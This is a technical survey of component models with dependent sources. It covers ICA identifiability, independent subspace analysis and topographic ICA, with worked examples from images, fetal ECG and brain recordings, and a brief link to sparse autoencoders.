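# Independent subspace analysis, topographic ICA and other component models with dependent sources

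## What independence gives in component analysis, and the dependence it leaves

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from measurements that mix them together. Neuroscientists use it to remove eye blinks and muscle noise from brain recordings, and vision researchers have used it to find the elementary features of photographs. The method assumes that the hidden signals are statistically independent, and its basic theory, mostly from the 1990s, establishes what can be recovered under that assumption. Real signals often violate it. From 1998 onward, researchers built models that keep the linear mixing but let some of the hidden signals depend on one another, whether within groups, between neighbours on a map, or only through their changing variances.

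### Two sources and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, introduce the model with two people who speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. In matrix form this is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the sources, or components, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the direction that one source adds to the data. An analyst who knew A could invert it to recover the voices, but in ICA the analyst has only x and must estimate both A and s from it. The basic model leaves out noise and time delays and has as many sources as recordings.

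The matrix A cannot be fully recovered from the data. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, so the scale of each source is set by convention, usually by giving it a variance of one. Its sign is still undetermined, and so is the order of the sources, since nothing in the data marks one source as the first.

Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the rest of the problem with two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives a variance of one. Plotted against each other, the sources fill a square. The mixing matrix A has columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), and it turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along those two columns. One could estimate A by finding the edges, but this works only for uniform sources. The mixtures x₁ and x₂ are dependent, because when x₁ reaches its maximum, both sources must be at theirs, and that fixes x₂.

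### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two variables are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero, or E[y₁y₂] = E[y₁]E[y₂], where E is the expected value. They are independent when their joint density is the product of their separate densities. Independence implies that E[h₁(y₁)h₂(y₂)] = E[h₁(y₁)]E[h₂(y₂)] for every pair of functions h₁ and h₂. Zero correlation is the single case where both are the identity function.

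An example from Hyvärinen and Oja shows that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Let the pair (y₁, y₂) take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The covariance is zero. But one variable is always zero when the other is not, so E[y₁²y₂²] is 0. If the variables were independent, it would equal E[y₁²]E[y₂²], which is 1/4.

This particular dependence can be removed. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees moves them to the corners of a square, with coordinates ±1/√2 in every combination of signs. The new coordinates are independent, like two separate coin tosses. The original pair was therefore a rotated version of an independent pair, and finding such a rotation is most of what ICA does.

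### Whitening leaves a rotation

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means transforming them linearly to have zero mean and identity covariance. One way is to factor the covariance matrix of x as EDEᵀ, where E is the orthogonal matrix of eigenvectors and D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and then multiply the centred data by ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ. The whitened data still follow the model, with a new mixing matrix Ã. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance of the whitened data is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity, so Ã is orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

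Requiring the matrix to be orthogonal cuts the number of unknowns by more than half. A general n × n matrix has n² free entries and an orthogonal one has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so 100 dimensions leave 4,950 unknowns instead of 10,000. In two dimensions, only a single angle remains, apart from the choice of a reflection. In the example above, the mixtures have a correlation of about 0.87. Whitening removes it and turns the parallelogram back into a square, but the square is tilted about 11 degrees from the axes, and this angle still has to be found.

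Covariance cannot identify the rotation, since every rotation of white data is also white. If both sources are Gaussian, nothing else can identify it either. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with unit variance is (1/2π)exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation, so it gives no information about the columns of A.

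The Gaussian pair is an example of a spherical distribution, one that no rotation changes. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, point out that when the sources are spherical, the data can determine the mixing only up to an orthogonal transformation. Many spherical distributions are far from Gaussian, but only the Gaussian has independent coordinates, which is why classical ICA has to exclude Gaussian sources and no other kind.

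### Comon's theorem

Pierre Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) established the field's central result. If A is square and invertible, the sources are mutually independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scaling of its columns. One Gaussian source is allowed because the directions of the other sources in the whitened space leave only one direction for it. Mesters and Zwiernik note that the result follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

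Comon also defines ICA more loosely, as the search for a linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components. This definition applies to any data, so an algorithm based on it will return the least dependent components it can find, even if no independent ones exist. The theorem applies to those components only if independent ones do exist.

### Kurtosis and cumulants

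How does an algorithm find the angle? Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than their parts, so a direction that mixes two sources should look more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. The classical measure is kurtosis, which for a variable with zero mean is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])².

Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions such as the uniform (−1.2 at unit variance), and positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Sparse sources, which are near zero most of the time and occasionally large, have heavy tails. For independent sources of unit variance, a whitened direction at angle θ gives y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ, and its kurtosis is cos⁴θ·kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ·kurt(s₂). With two uniform sources, that is −1.2 when y equals either source and only −0.6 halfway between them. An algorithm can therefore find a source by changing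 the angle until the absolute kurtosis peaks. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few outliers can badly distort a kurtosis estimate, so in practice they prefer smoother measures of non-Gaussianity, which are used in the same way.

Kurtosis is one of the statistics called cumulants. The cumulants of order r form an array with r indices, the cumulant tensor. At order two, this is the covariance matrix. At order four, its diagonal entries are the kurtoses of the single variables, and its off-diagonal entries, the cross-cumulants, involve two or more variables. For uncorrelated variables with zero mean, the cross-cumulant that takes s₁ twice and s₂ twice is E[s₁²s₂²] − E[s₁²]E[s₂²]. Mesters and Zwiernik recall that variables are independent exactly when the cumulant tensor is diagonal at every order from two upward. For jointly Gaussian variables, all cumulants above order two vanish, so a diagonal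 covariance matrix is enough for independence.

Two whitened variables have five distinct fourth-order cumulants. Three of these are off-diagonal, and ICA can adjust only one angle to make all three zero. The third-order cumulants add two more conditions, and every higher order adds more. One angle meets all of these conditions if the data came from independent sources, but not for data in general. Hyvärinen (2013) makes the same argument with functions instead of cumulants in *Independent component analysis*, a review of the field's later work. Independence requires every pair of nonlinear transformations of the components to be uncorrelated. That gives infinitely many conditions, but a linear transformation has only finitely many parameters.

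### Energy correlation

One form of leftover dependence recurs so often that most of the later models start from it. The energy of a source is its square, and two sources have an energy correlation when their squares are correlated, even if the sources themselves are not. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, explain it with a shared variance. Take two independent variables z₁ and z₂ with zero mean and unit variance, and a random factor σ that is independent of both, and set

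s₁ = z₁σ and s₂ = z₂σ.

The factor σ works like a common volume control. The sources are uncorrelated, since E[s₁s₂] = E[z₁]E[z₂]E[σ²] = 0. For the squares,

cov(s₁², s₂²) = E[z₁²]E[z₂²]E[σ⁴] − E[z₁²]E[σ²]·E[z₂²]E[σ²] = E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])²,

which is the variance of σ². It is positive unless σ² is constant. Knowing that s₁ is large tells an observer that the volume is probably up, so s₂ is probably large too, but it gives no hint of the sign of s₂. If σ² is 0.2 half the time and 1.8 the other half, the covariance of the squares is 0.64. The four-point example has a covariance of −1/4, because there the variables exclude each other instead of rising together.

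What does a shared variance do to the search for the angle? Scale σ so that E[σ²] = 1, write v for the variance of σ², and let z₁ and z₂ have the same kurtosis κ. Expanding the fourth power of s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ gives a kurtosis of

3v + (1 + v)κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The shared variance raises the kurtosis by 3v in every direction, and the part that varies with the angle keeps its shape. If κ is positive, the peaks still lie exactly on the true sources, even though the sources are dependent. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, κ is zero and the curve is flat. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that the pair is then spherical, so its heavy tails do not help identify the axes. This is true even though each source has a kurtosis of 3v. If κ is negative, the search can find the wrong directions. For uniform z and v = 0.64, the kurtosis is about −0.05 along the sources and 0.94 halfway between them, so an algorithm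 that maximizes absolute kurtosis chooses the halfway directions.

This calculation partly explains an empirical remark in Hyvärinen's review that ICA seems fairly robust against some violations of independence and often estimates the decomposition well even when the components are far from independent. It also supports limiting the remark to some violations, because recovery depends on the kind of dependence the sources have and on what remains non-Gaussian after the shared part is removed.

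### What ICA leaves in images and brain recordings

The subject began with the observation that the components ICA estimates are often not independent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki wrote in 2001 that one can very often find pairs of estimated components that are clearly dependent. They took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from wildlife photographs and estimated the mutual information between pairs of components, which is zero only if the two are independent. The average was about 30% lower with ordinary ICA than with principal component analysis, which only removes correlation, so about 70% of the dependence remained. The estimate used only 100 pairs, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

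*Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008) compares ICA with a randomly chosen transform that also decorrelates the pixels, and finds that the two remove similar amounts of redundancy. Most of the gain over raw pixels comes from decorrelation, which whitening already provides, and only a small fraction from finding the right rotation. *Visual Information flow in Wilson-Cowan networks* (2019) lists several ways in which earlier researchers had shown the dependence that remains. Some plotted one image filter's response against its neighbour's and found a bow-tie shape, in which the average stays at zero while the spread widens as the neighbour responds more strongly. Others correlated the energies directly or measured mutual information, which is highest for neighbouring filters and falls with distance.

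Linear ICA does not produce independent coefficients on photographs, and *On the Suitable Domain for SVM Training in Image Coding* (2013) offers occlusion as the intuitive explanation. The model builds a picture by adding patterns together, but objects in a scene hide one another. According to Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, the set of candidate components for images also appears to be larger than an algorithm can estimate at one time, perhaps infinite. Different starting points give different components, so each run returns a somewhat arbitrary selection.

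The evidence from brain recordings is more qualitative. The same three researchers analysed two minutes of magnetoencephalography, a recording of the magnetic fields around the head, from 122 sensors. The subject had to blink, move the eyes sideways and bite the teeth together for 20 seconds. Of the 20 signals extracted, seven corresponded to the biting and two more to eye movements and blinks. The same biting accounts for all seven signals, so there is little reason to expect them to be independent. The researchers obtained these signals with their new topographic method, though they describe them as very similar to those from ordinary ICA, and they published no dependence figures for them. In finance, Mesters and Zwiernik give the example of stock returns, whose variances often depend on common components.

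### The same model inside neural networks

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the vector it computes at a layer is called an activation. Interpretability researchers commonly treat an activation as a sum of feature directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, and its strength sets how much of one fixed direction goes into the sum. This is x = As again, with the directions as the columns of A and the strengths as the sources. To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The coefficient of each direction is called a latent. Unlike the mixing matrix in square ICA, an SAE's dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so whitening no longer reduces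 the problem to a rotation and the square form of Comon's theorem does not apply. The standard training objective favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents and has no term that measures whether the latents are independent.

There is little reason to expect features to be independent, and they often come in dependent families. Features for French text and French legal terms will tend to be active together, so their energies are positively correlated, like those of two sources under one volume control. Features for "Tuesday" and "Friday" exclude each other at the same word, like the variables in the four-point example. A network might also represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two coordinates that mean little separately. If the positions covered the circle evenly, the pair's distribution would be spherical and would give no reason to prefer one choice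 of axes to another. An SAE that must describe the circle with single directions would still have to choose which directions to use.

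## Grouping sources into independent subspaces, 1998 to 2000

*Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) generalized ICA by letting a source have several coordinates, which may depend on one another, and requiring independence only between sources. For example, seven of the 20 signals in the magnetoencephalography recording came from the same act of biting, so they may not be independent. An analyst can treat them as one source with seven coordinates that is independent of the other sources. This model is called multidimensional ICA or independent subspace analysis (ISA).

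### A sum of independent vectors

Cardoso started from ordinary ICA, where x = As is the sum a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and aᵢ is the i-th column of A. The scale ambiguity of ICA affects aᵢ and sᵢ separately, but it does not change their product or the line on which the product always lies. Cardoso showed that the ICA model can be identified uniquely from the data if it is described by these lines, or one-dimensional subspaces, instead of by the entries of A.

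With a block of sources, a plane or a larger subspace replaces the line. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Cardoso co-supervised, writes the data as

x = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, with xᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the vector of the mᵢ sources in block i, and Aᵢ holds the corresponding columns of A. Sources in the same block may depend on one another, but the vectors of different blocks are independent. For any invertible mᵢ × mᵢ matrix Z, AᵢZ⁻¹ and Zsᵢ give the same xᵢ as Aᵢ and sᵢ. Since the model places no constraints on the distribution within a block, an analyst cannot determine the columns of Aᵢ from any amount of data. The analyst can recover at most xᵢ and the subspace in which it lies, because these are the same for every Z.

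Suppose three sensors record a two-dimensional block with columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a single source with column (1, 1, 1), and at one moment they read (3, 2, 1). Only the single source reaches the third sensor, so it contributes (1, 1, 1) and the block contributes (2, 1, 0). The block's original columns give source values of 2 and 1. An analyst who picks (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) instead gets 1.5 and 0.5, but the block's contribution is still (2, 1, 0).

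The step from (3, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0) is an oblique projection. It moves the data point parallel to the directions of the other blocks until it reaches the block's own subspace. A perpendicular projection onto the plane would give (3, 2, 0), which still contains part of the single source. In general, the projection matrix is Pᵢ = AᵢBᵢ, where Bᵢ holds the rows of A⁻¹ that belong to block i. A change of coordinates inside the block multiplies Aᵢ by Z⁻¹ and Bᵢ by Z, which leaves Pᵢ unchanged.

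### A mother's heart and a fetal heart

Cardoso's example was an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's voltages at the skin. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen pick up both her heartbeat and the fetus's, and the task is to separate them. According to Sharma and Paliwal, in *Subspace Independent Component Analysis using Vector Kurtosis*, Cardoso argued that a two-dimensional component for the mother and a one-dimensional component for the fetus modelled the recording well. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) proposed ICA for the same task in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Blind Source Subspace Separation*.

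Lahat explains why one heart needs two dimensions by pointing to a model of the heart as an electric dipole that rotates in space. A dipole has a strength and a direction, and the voltage it produces at each electrode is a weighted sum of its coordinates. If the dipole only grew and shrank along a fixed axis, every electrode would record the same waveform at a different height, and one source would be enough. Because the dipole rotates, the waveforms differ in shape from one electrode to the next. Its coordinates all come from the same heartbeat, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent.

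There is also no reason to prefer one pair of axes for the maternal block over another. The mother's contribution to each electrode is still well defined, and subtracting it leaves the fetal signal. The dipole of the fetal heart presumably rotates too, so the heart's single dimension is probably an approximation to a weak signal. Lahat notes that the number of dimensions may change during pregnancy.

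Cardoso also discussed how to adapt standard ICA algorithms to the new model. The simplest approach is to run ordinary ICA, as if every source were independent, and then group its outputs. Lahat later analysed this approach for methods that use only covariances from successive segments of the signal, and proved that its expected error is larger than the lowest error achievable by a method that uses the correct groups.

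### A density that depends only on the norm

Cardoso's definition does not specify the distribution inside a block. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (2000), Hyvärinen and Hoyer assumed that the density inside each block depends only on the block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared sources. Such a density is spherical, so every direction inside the block is equally likely.

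The assumption gives a simple likelihood, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, a shorter conference paper, also state. Let W be the estimate of A⁻¹. Its rows w₁, …, wₙ are filters, and the output of filter i for data point xₜ is wᵢᵀxₜ. For T data points and J blocks, with Sⱼ as the set of filters in block j, the log-likelihood is

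log L(W) = Σₜ Σⱼ G( Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} (wᵢᵀxₜ)² ) + T log|det W|.

The innermost sum is the squared norm of block j for one data point. The function G maps it to the log of the block's probability density. Because the blocks are independent, their joint density is a product, so their log densities add. The sum over t follows in the same way from treating the data points as independent draws.

The last term comes from the change of variables from s to x, which rescales volumes by |det W|. It also keeps the problem well posed. If G is largest at zero, shrinking every filter towards zero would raise the double sum, but log|det W| would fall towards minus infinity. This term also falls towards minus infinity as two filters become parallel, which prevents the algorithm from finding one source twice.

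For photographs, Hyvärinen and Hoyer suggest G(u) = −α√u + β, with constants α and β. For a block of one source, this gives the two-sided exponential density, a common choice for sparse sources. In larger blocks, the energies (squared values) of the sources are positively correlated. In a block of four sources with unit variance, the covariance of two energies is 0.4. In *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen say that the sources in a block tend to be active at the same time.

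### One gradient step

After whitening, one can restrict W to orthogonal matrices. Then |det W| is 1 and the last term of the likelihood vanishes. This shortcut is common, but Lahat points out that whitening with a covariance matrix estimated from finite data introduces errors that no later rotation can undo.

The log-likelihood then reduces to −α times the sum of all block norms, plus a constant. An orthogonal W also leaves the total energy of each data point unchanged, so W only determines how that energy is distributed among the outputs. Suppose that two filters have outputs 3 and 4 and all other outputs are zero. If the two filters belong to the same block, the sum of norms is 5, the same as for outputs of 5 and 0 in that block. If they belong to different blocks, the sum is 7 and the likelihood is lower. Maximizing the likelihood therefore concentrates the energy of each data point in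 few blocks, regardless of how it is spread within a block.

To improve W by gradient ascent, one differentiates the log-likelihood with respect to each filter. Write yᵢₜ for the output wᵢᵀxₜ and uⱼₜ for the squared norm of the block that contains filter i. The gradient is

Σₜ 2G′(uⱼₜ) yᵢₜ xₜ = −α Σₜ (yᵢₜ/√uⱼₜ) xₜ.

The fraction is the output yᵢₜ divided by the norm of its whole block, so each filter's update depends on the other filters in the block. In ordinary ICA with the same G, the fraction would be the sign of yᵢₜ. The algorithm adds a small multiple of the gradient to each filter and then makes the filters perpendicular and of unit length again, so each step rotates them overall.

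Suppose a data point has outputs 3 and 4 in one block and 1 and 0 in another, so the blocks' norms are 5 and 1 and sum to 6. If the filter with output 4 turns by 0.1 radians towards the filter with output 1, and the latter turns by the same angle to keep the two perpendicular, their outputs change to about 4.08 and 0.60. The norms become 5.06 and 0.60, and their sum falls to 5.66. The log-likelihood rises by 0.34α because energy has moved from the weaker block to the stronger one. Rotating the two filters of a single block into each other would change neither norm.

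A real step averages over all data points. For filter i in a block with norm n₁ and filter k in a block with norm n₂, a rotation by a small angle ε changes the log-likelihood of one data point by approximately

αε · yᵢyₖ(1/n₂ − 1/n₁).

The product yᵢyₖ is positive for some data points and negative for others. The algorithm converges when the average of this expression is zero for every pair of filters in different blocks.

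### Forty blocks on photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied the model to patches of 16 × 16 pixels, taken at random places in black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They removed the average brightness of each patch and used principal component analysis to reduce the 256 pixel dimensions to 160. They then fitted 40 blocks of four dimensions each.

Ordinary ICA on such patches finds small groups of stripes that fade out towards their edges, a pattern called a Gabor function. Each pattern has a position, an orientation, a spatial frequency (how closely its stripes are spaced) and a phase (where the light and dark stripes fall within it). The new model found similar patterns in blocks of four. Patterns in the same block had about the same orientation and frequency, and their positions were close but not identical, while their phases differed considerably.

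When two filters have stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, input stripes of matching orientation and spacing at phase φ produce outputs r cos φ and r sin φ, where r depends on the contrast of the input. As the input stripes drift across the patch, each output swings between r and −r, but the sum of the squares stays at r²(cos²φ + sin²φ) = r². The norm therefore responds to the stripes regardless of their phase. Including filters at slightly different positions extends this tolerance to small shifts. Hyvärinen and Hoyer report that blocks of four tolerated shifts much better than blocks of two.

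Simple and complex cells in the primary visual cortex differ in the same way. A simple cell responds roughly like a single linear filter, so its response depends on where the light and dark stripes fall. A complex cell also prefers a certain orientation and spacing, but responds at any phase and tolerates small shifts. The classical energy model of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart. Hyvärinen and Hoyer therefore interpret the single filters as simple cells and the block norms as complex cells.

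Only part of this resemblance came from the photographs. Hyvärinen and Hoyer built the squaring and adding into the density, but a norm is not automatically insensitive to phase. If a block combined four filters of different orientations, its norm would still rise and fall as stripes drifted past. The grouping of filters that differ mainly in phase comes from the data, since the likelihood has no terms for orientation, frequency or phase. A likely reason for this grouping is that an edge in a photograph can fall at any phase, while its contrast scales the responses of both filters in a pair.

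Earlier methods had used the order of the images to find invariant features. Teuvo Kohonen's adaptive-subspace self-organizing map, a neural network that learns subspaces, needed successive patches to come from nearby places, as in a slowly changing film. Hyvärinen and Hoyer drew each patch independently, so their result shows that still photographs contain enough information for the grouping.

### The norm as the strength of a feature

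Kohonen's work also supplied the idea that a feature can be a whole subspace. Under this principle, the strength of the feature in an input x is the norm of the projection of x onto the subspace, or its square:

F(x) = Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} (wᵢᵀx)².

The four outputs of a block form a vector with a length and a direction. The length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the direction indicates which version is present, such as stripes at a particular phase. In a spherical distribution, length and direction are independent, so a strong feature is no more likely to appear in one version than in another.

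Cardoso's matrix Z can stretch one axis of a block and shrink another, which changes the norm. The norm is therefore well defined only by a convention that the sources within a block are uncorrelated and have unit variance. This limits Z to rotations and reflections, which preserve length. Two analysts who find the same block will then get the same strength for its feature, even if all their filters differ.

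### What each assumption contributes

*Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, 2014) treats the grouping of sources and the use of a norm within each group as separate assumptions. It credits the first to Cardoso and takes the second from the classic model of complex cells. Independence between groups lets an analyst attribute part of the data to the mother's heart and the rest to the fetus without assuming anything about the shape of either signal.

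Spherical symmetry makes estimation practical because it reduces the four-dimensional density for each block to a function of one variable. Hyvärinen and Hoyer use the same function for all 40 blocks. The symmetry also means that any rotation of the four filters within a block gives exactly the same likelihood, so the individual Gabor patterns in the published figure are one choice among infinitely many. This matters little for two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, because rotating the pair only shifts both phases. But rotating four filters at different positions can blend patterns from different places.

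The symmetry assumption is often false. A beating heart repeats much the same sequence of voltages, so its block should favour some directions over others. The gradient condition suggests that the subspaces can still be recovered. If the blocks are independent and every source has zero mean, the average of yᵢyₖ/n₂ is the average of yᵢ times the average of yₖ/n₂, which is zero. The other half of the expression is also zero for the same reason. The true subspaces are therefore a stationary point whatever the distribution inside them. For them to be a maximum, the block norms must also be sparse enough to suit the chosen G. Hyvärinen and Hoyer argue that projections of visual data onto practically any subspace meet this requirement.

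### Choosing the block size by hand

Neither assumption determines how large the blocks are. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose four dimensions for every block, and since four worked better than two for shifts, this choice partly determined the degree of shift tolerance in their result. There is also no obvious reason for patterns in photographs to fall into 40 equal-sized groups with sharp boundaries. Their next model dropped the boundaries by letting neighbourhoods overlap.

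Sharma and Paliwal's own experiment with the fetal electrocardiogram shows the effect a wrong block size can have. They used five seconds of recording from four abdominal electrodes (2,500 samples at 500 per second) and fitted two blocks of two dimensions each, whereas Cardoso had used one block of two dimensions and one of a single dimension. Two of the four outputs showed the mother's heartbeat and one showed the fetus's. The fourth followed neither heart, and they attributed it to electrode noise. The method still isolated the fetal heartbeat, but the norm of the second block would combine it with the noise. Sharma and Paliwal take the result as proof that their approach is valid, but the appearance of a few traces from one recording is weak evidence. They list the choice of block dimension among their open questions.

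A block that is too small causes a different failure. If the mother's heart needs two dimensions and the model allows one, the second coordinate has to go into another block, which makes the two blocks dependent. No assignment of sources to blocks then satisfies the model's central assumption that the blocks are independent.

Researchers can test the grouping by comparing how well models with and without blocks fit the data. In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen says that his 2007 paper with Köster shows that ISA models natural images better than ordinary ICA by a statistical criterion. Researchers also developed methods, mostly after 2000, that estimate the block sizes from the data, but a correct size may not exist. Lahat separated simulated sky maps into the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) and the emission of our own galaxy. The number of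 dimensions needed for a good separation did not necessarily match the number of physical processes behind the galactic emission. Lahat therefore looked for an effective dimension that was large enough to hold most of the emission's energy and small enough to keep the estimation stable.

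## Arranging sources on a map, 2001 to 2017

In a model with separate blocks, two sources either belong to the same block or are independent. Topographic ICA, which Hyvärinen and colleagues published in 2001, allows degrees of dependence between these extremes. It gives each source a position on a line, a ring or a grid. Nearby sources have correlated energies, and sources far apart are independent. Each source has its own neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap.

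### From hidden variables to data

Suppose that eight sources sit on a ring. The model generates a data point in four steps:

1. Draw eight independent non-negative variables u₁, …, u₈, one for each position.
2. Give source i the standard deviation σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ).
3. Draw eight independent variables z₁, …, z₈ with zero mean and unit variance, and set sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ.
4. Mix the sources: x = As.

The neighbourhood function h(i,k) determines which hidden variables affect which source. In a simple version, h(i,k) is 1 when positions i and k are at most m steps apart and 0 otherwise. With m = 1, the variance of source 1 depends on u₈, u₁ and u₂. The function φ is monotonic and converts the sum into a standard deviation. The analyst chooses both h and φ in advance.

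These sources are uncorrelated, and any dependence between them comes from their variances. The covariance of two sources' energies equals the covariance of their variances, σᵢ² and σⱼ². On the ring with m = 1, sources 1 and 2 share u₁ and u₂, sources 1 and 3 share only u₂, and sources 1 and 4 share nothing. Source 1 is therefore independent of sources 4, 5 and 6, but it depends on the other four, which lie up to two steps away, twice the reach of the neighbourhood.

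Hyvärinen and colleagues conjectured that nearby sources have a positive energy correlation for any monotonic φ. A standard inequality from probability theory supports this conjecture. If two functions both increase, or both decrease, in each of several independent variables, their covariance cannot be negative.

Ordinary ICA is the special case in which h(i,k) is 1 only for i = k, so each source has its own hidden variable. Disjoint blocks correspond to setting h(i,k) to 1 whenever i and k are in the same block. All sources in a block then have the same σ, and if the z's are Gaussian, the block has a spherical distribution.

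### What overlap does for the axes

Unlike a spherical block, overlapping neighbourhoods give information about the axes, even when the z's are Gaussian. Let v be the variance of σ₁² and of σ₂², and let ρ be the correlation between σ₁² and σ₂². The kurtosis of s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ is then

3v[1 − 2(1 − ρ)cos²θ sin²θ].

For ρ = 1, as in a block, the kurtosis is the same at every angle. For any smaller ρ, it peaks exactly at the two sources. If σ² is the sum of three u's with equal variances, neighbours on the ring share two of the three, so ρ is 2/3. The kurtosis halfway between the two sources is then about 17% below the peak, compared with 50% for independent sources. An algorithm can still find the axes, but the signal is weaker, so it needs more data.

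This calculation covers one pair and one statistic, and Hyvärinen and colleagues did not prove that the whole model is identifiable. Mesters and Zwiernik's theorems on uncorrelated but dependent sources did not appear until 2022.

### An approximate likelihood

An analyst observes x but not the u's, so computing the exact likelihood of each data point requires integrating over all possible values of the u's. With 160 sources, this integral has 160 dimensions and no closed form. Monte Carlo methods could estimate it, but they would require a lot of computation.

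Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore looked for an approximation. They took the z's to be Gaussian and set φ(y) = 1/√y, so that a large u makes its surroundings quiet. Given the u's, the density of the sources is

p(s|u) = (2π)^(−n/2) · Πᵢ √(Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ) · exp(−½ Σᵢ sᵢ² Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ).

Changing the order of the double sum in the exponent gives Σₖ uₖeₖ, where

eₖ = Σᵢ h(i,k)sᵢ²

is the local energy around position k. The exponential is now a product of factors that contain one u each. If there were nothing else in the formula, the large integral would split into n one-dimensional integrals. The square roots prevent this, because each contains all the u's of a neighbourhood.

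The approximation keeps only one term under each root and replaces √(Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ) with √(h(i,i)uᵢ). Since none of the dropped terms is negative, the result is a lower bound on the density and therefore on the likelihood. The integral now splits, and the approximate log-likelihood is

log L̃(W) = Σₜ Σⱼ G( Σᵢ h(i,j)(wᵢᵀxₜ)² ) + T log|det W|.

The function G comes from the remaining one-dimensional integral:

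G(y) = log ∫ (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−uy/2) √(h(i,i)u) p(u) du,

where p(u) is the density of the hidden variables. If they are squares of standard Gaussian variables, G(y) is −log(1 + y) plus a constant. For most of their experiments, Hyvärinen and colleagues instead used −√(ε + y) with a small constant ε, which is nearly the function from their block model. With disjoint blocks, the formula counts each block's energy once per member and otherwise matches the likelihood of ISA.

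The bound is not tight. When the three u's in a neighbourhood are equal, the approximate root is too small by a factor of √3. A constant factor would not change which matrix W maximizes the likelihood, but this one varies with the u's, so the W that maximizes the approximation may differ from the one that maximizes the true likelihood.

To see how the formula produces a map, suppose that two of the eight sources on the ring have outputs 3 and 4, the others are zero, and G(y) = −√y. Each active source contributes to three local energies. If the two are adjacent, the nonzero local energies are 9, 25, 25 and 16, and their square roots sum to 17. The sum is 19 if the sources are two steps apart and 21 if they are further apart. The likelihood is therefore highest when sources that are active together occupy neighbouring positions. In ordinary ICA, exchanging two sources would not change the likelihood.

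As in the block model, the algorithm improves W by gradient ascent on whitened data. It moves filter i in the direction of the average of rᵢ(wᵢᵀx)x, where

rᵢ = Σₖ h(i,k) G′( Σⱼ h(k,j)(wⱼᵀx)² ).

The factor rᵢ combines the local energies of all neighbourhoods that include source i.

### Which orders are equivalent

In ICA, no amount of data can determine the order of the sources, and eight sources have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. In topographic ICA, a relabelling leaves the model unchanged only if it keeps the neighbourhood function h(i,k) the same for every pair of sources. On a ring of eight sources with nearest-neighbour links, the labels can be shifted by zero to seven places, with or without reversing their direction, which gives 8 × 2 = 16 such relabellings. The 40,320 orders therefore form 2,520 different maps, each with 16 equivalent versions.

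The signs remain free in both models, because a Gaussian z is symmetric and the likelihood uses only squares. This adds a factor of 2⁸ = 256. On a square torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, the equivalent versions come from shifts, rotations and reflections. A 25 × 25 torus has 5,000 of them.

These numbers come from counting the symmetries of h, not from a published theorem. The symmetries show which maps no data could tell apart, but they do not prove that an algorithm will find the right map among the rest, even with unlimited data.

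Hyvärinen and colleagues relied on simulation and conjecture to support the approximate method. They generated 20 sources on a ring, mixed them with a random matrix and ran the method with the true neighbourhood function. From several random starting points, it recovered all sources in the right order, up to the expected symmetries. Changing G made little difference, which supports their conjecture that its exact form does not affect consistency, as in ICA. The neighbourhoods were wide, with weights made by convolving a run of five ones with itself three times, which spreads them over at least 13 of the 20 positions.

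Unexpectedly, the algorithm found only local patches of the map when its neighbourhoods were narrower than the true ones, and somewhat wider neighbourhoods improved the result.

### Maps of image features

Hyvärinen and colleagues prepared 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs as they had for their block model, and placed the 160 sources on a torus. They then maximized the approximate likelihood for 50,000 patches. In the main runs, each neighbourhood was a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 positions.

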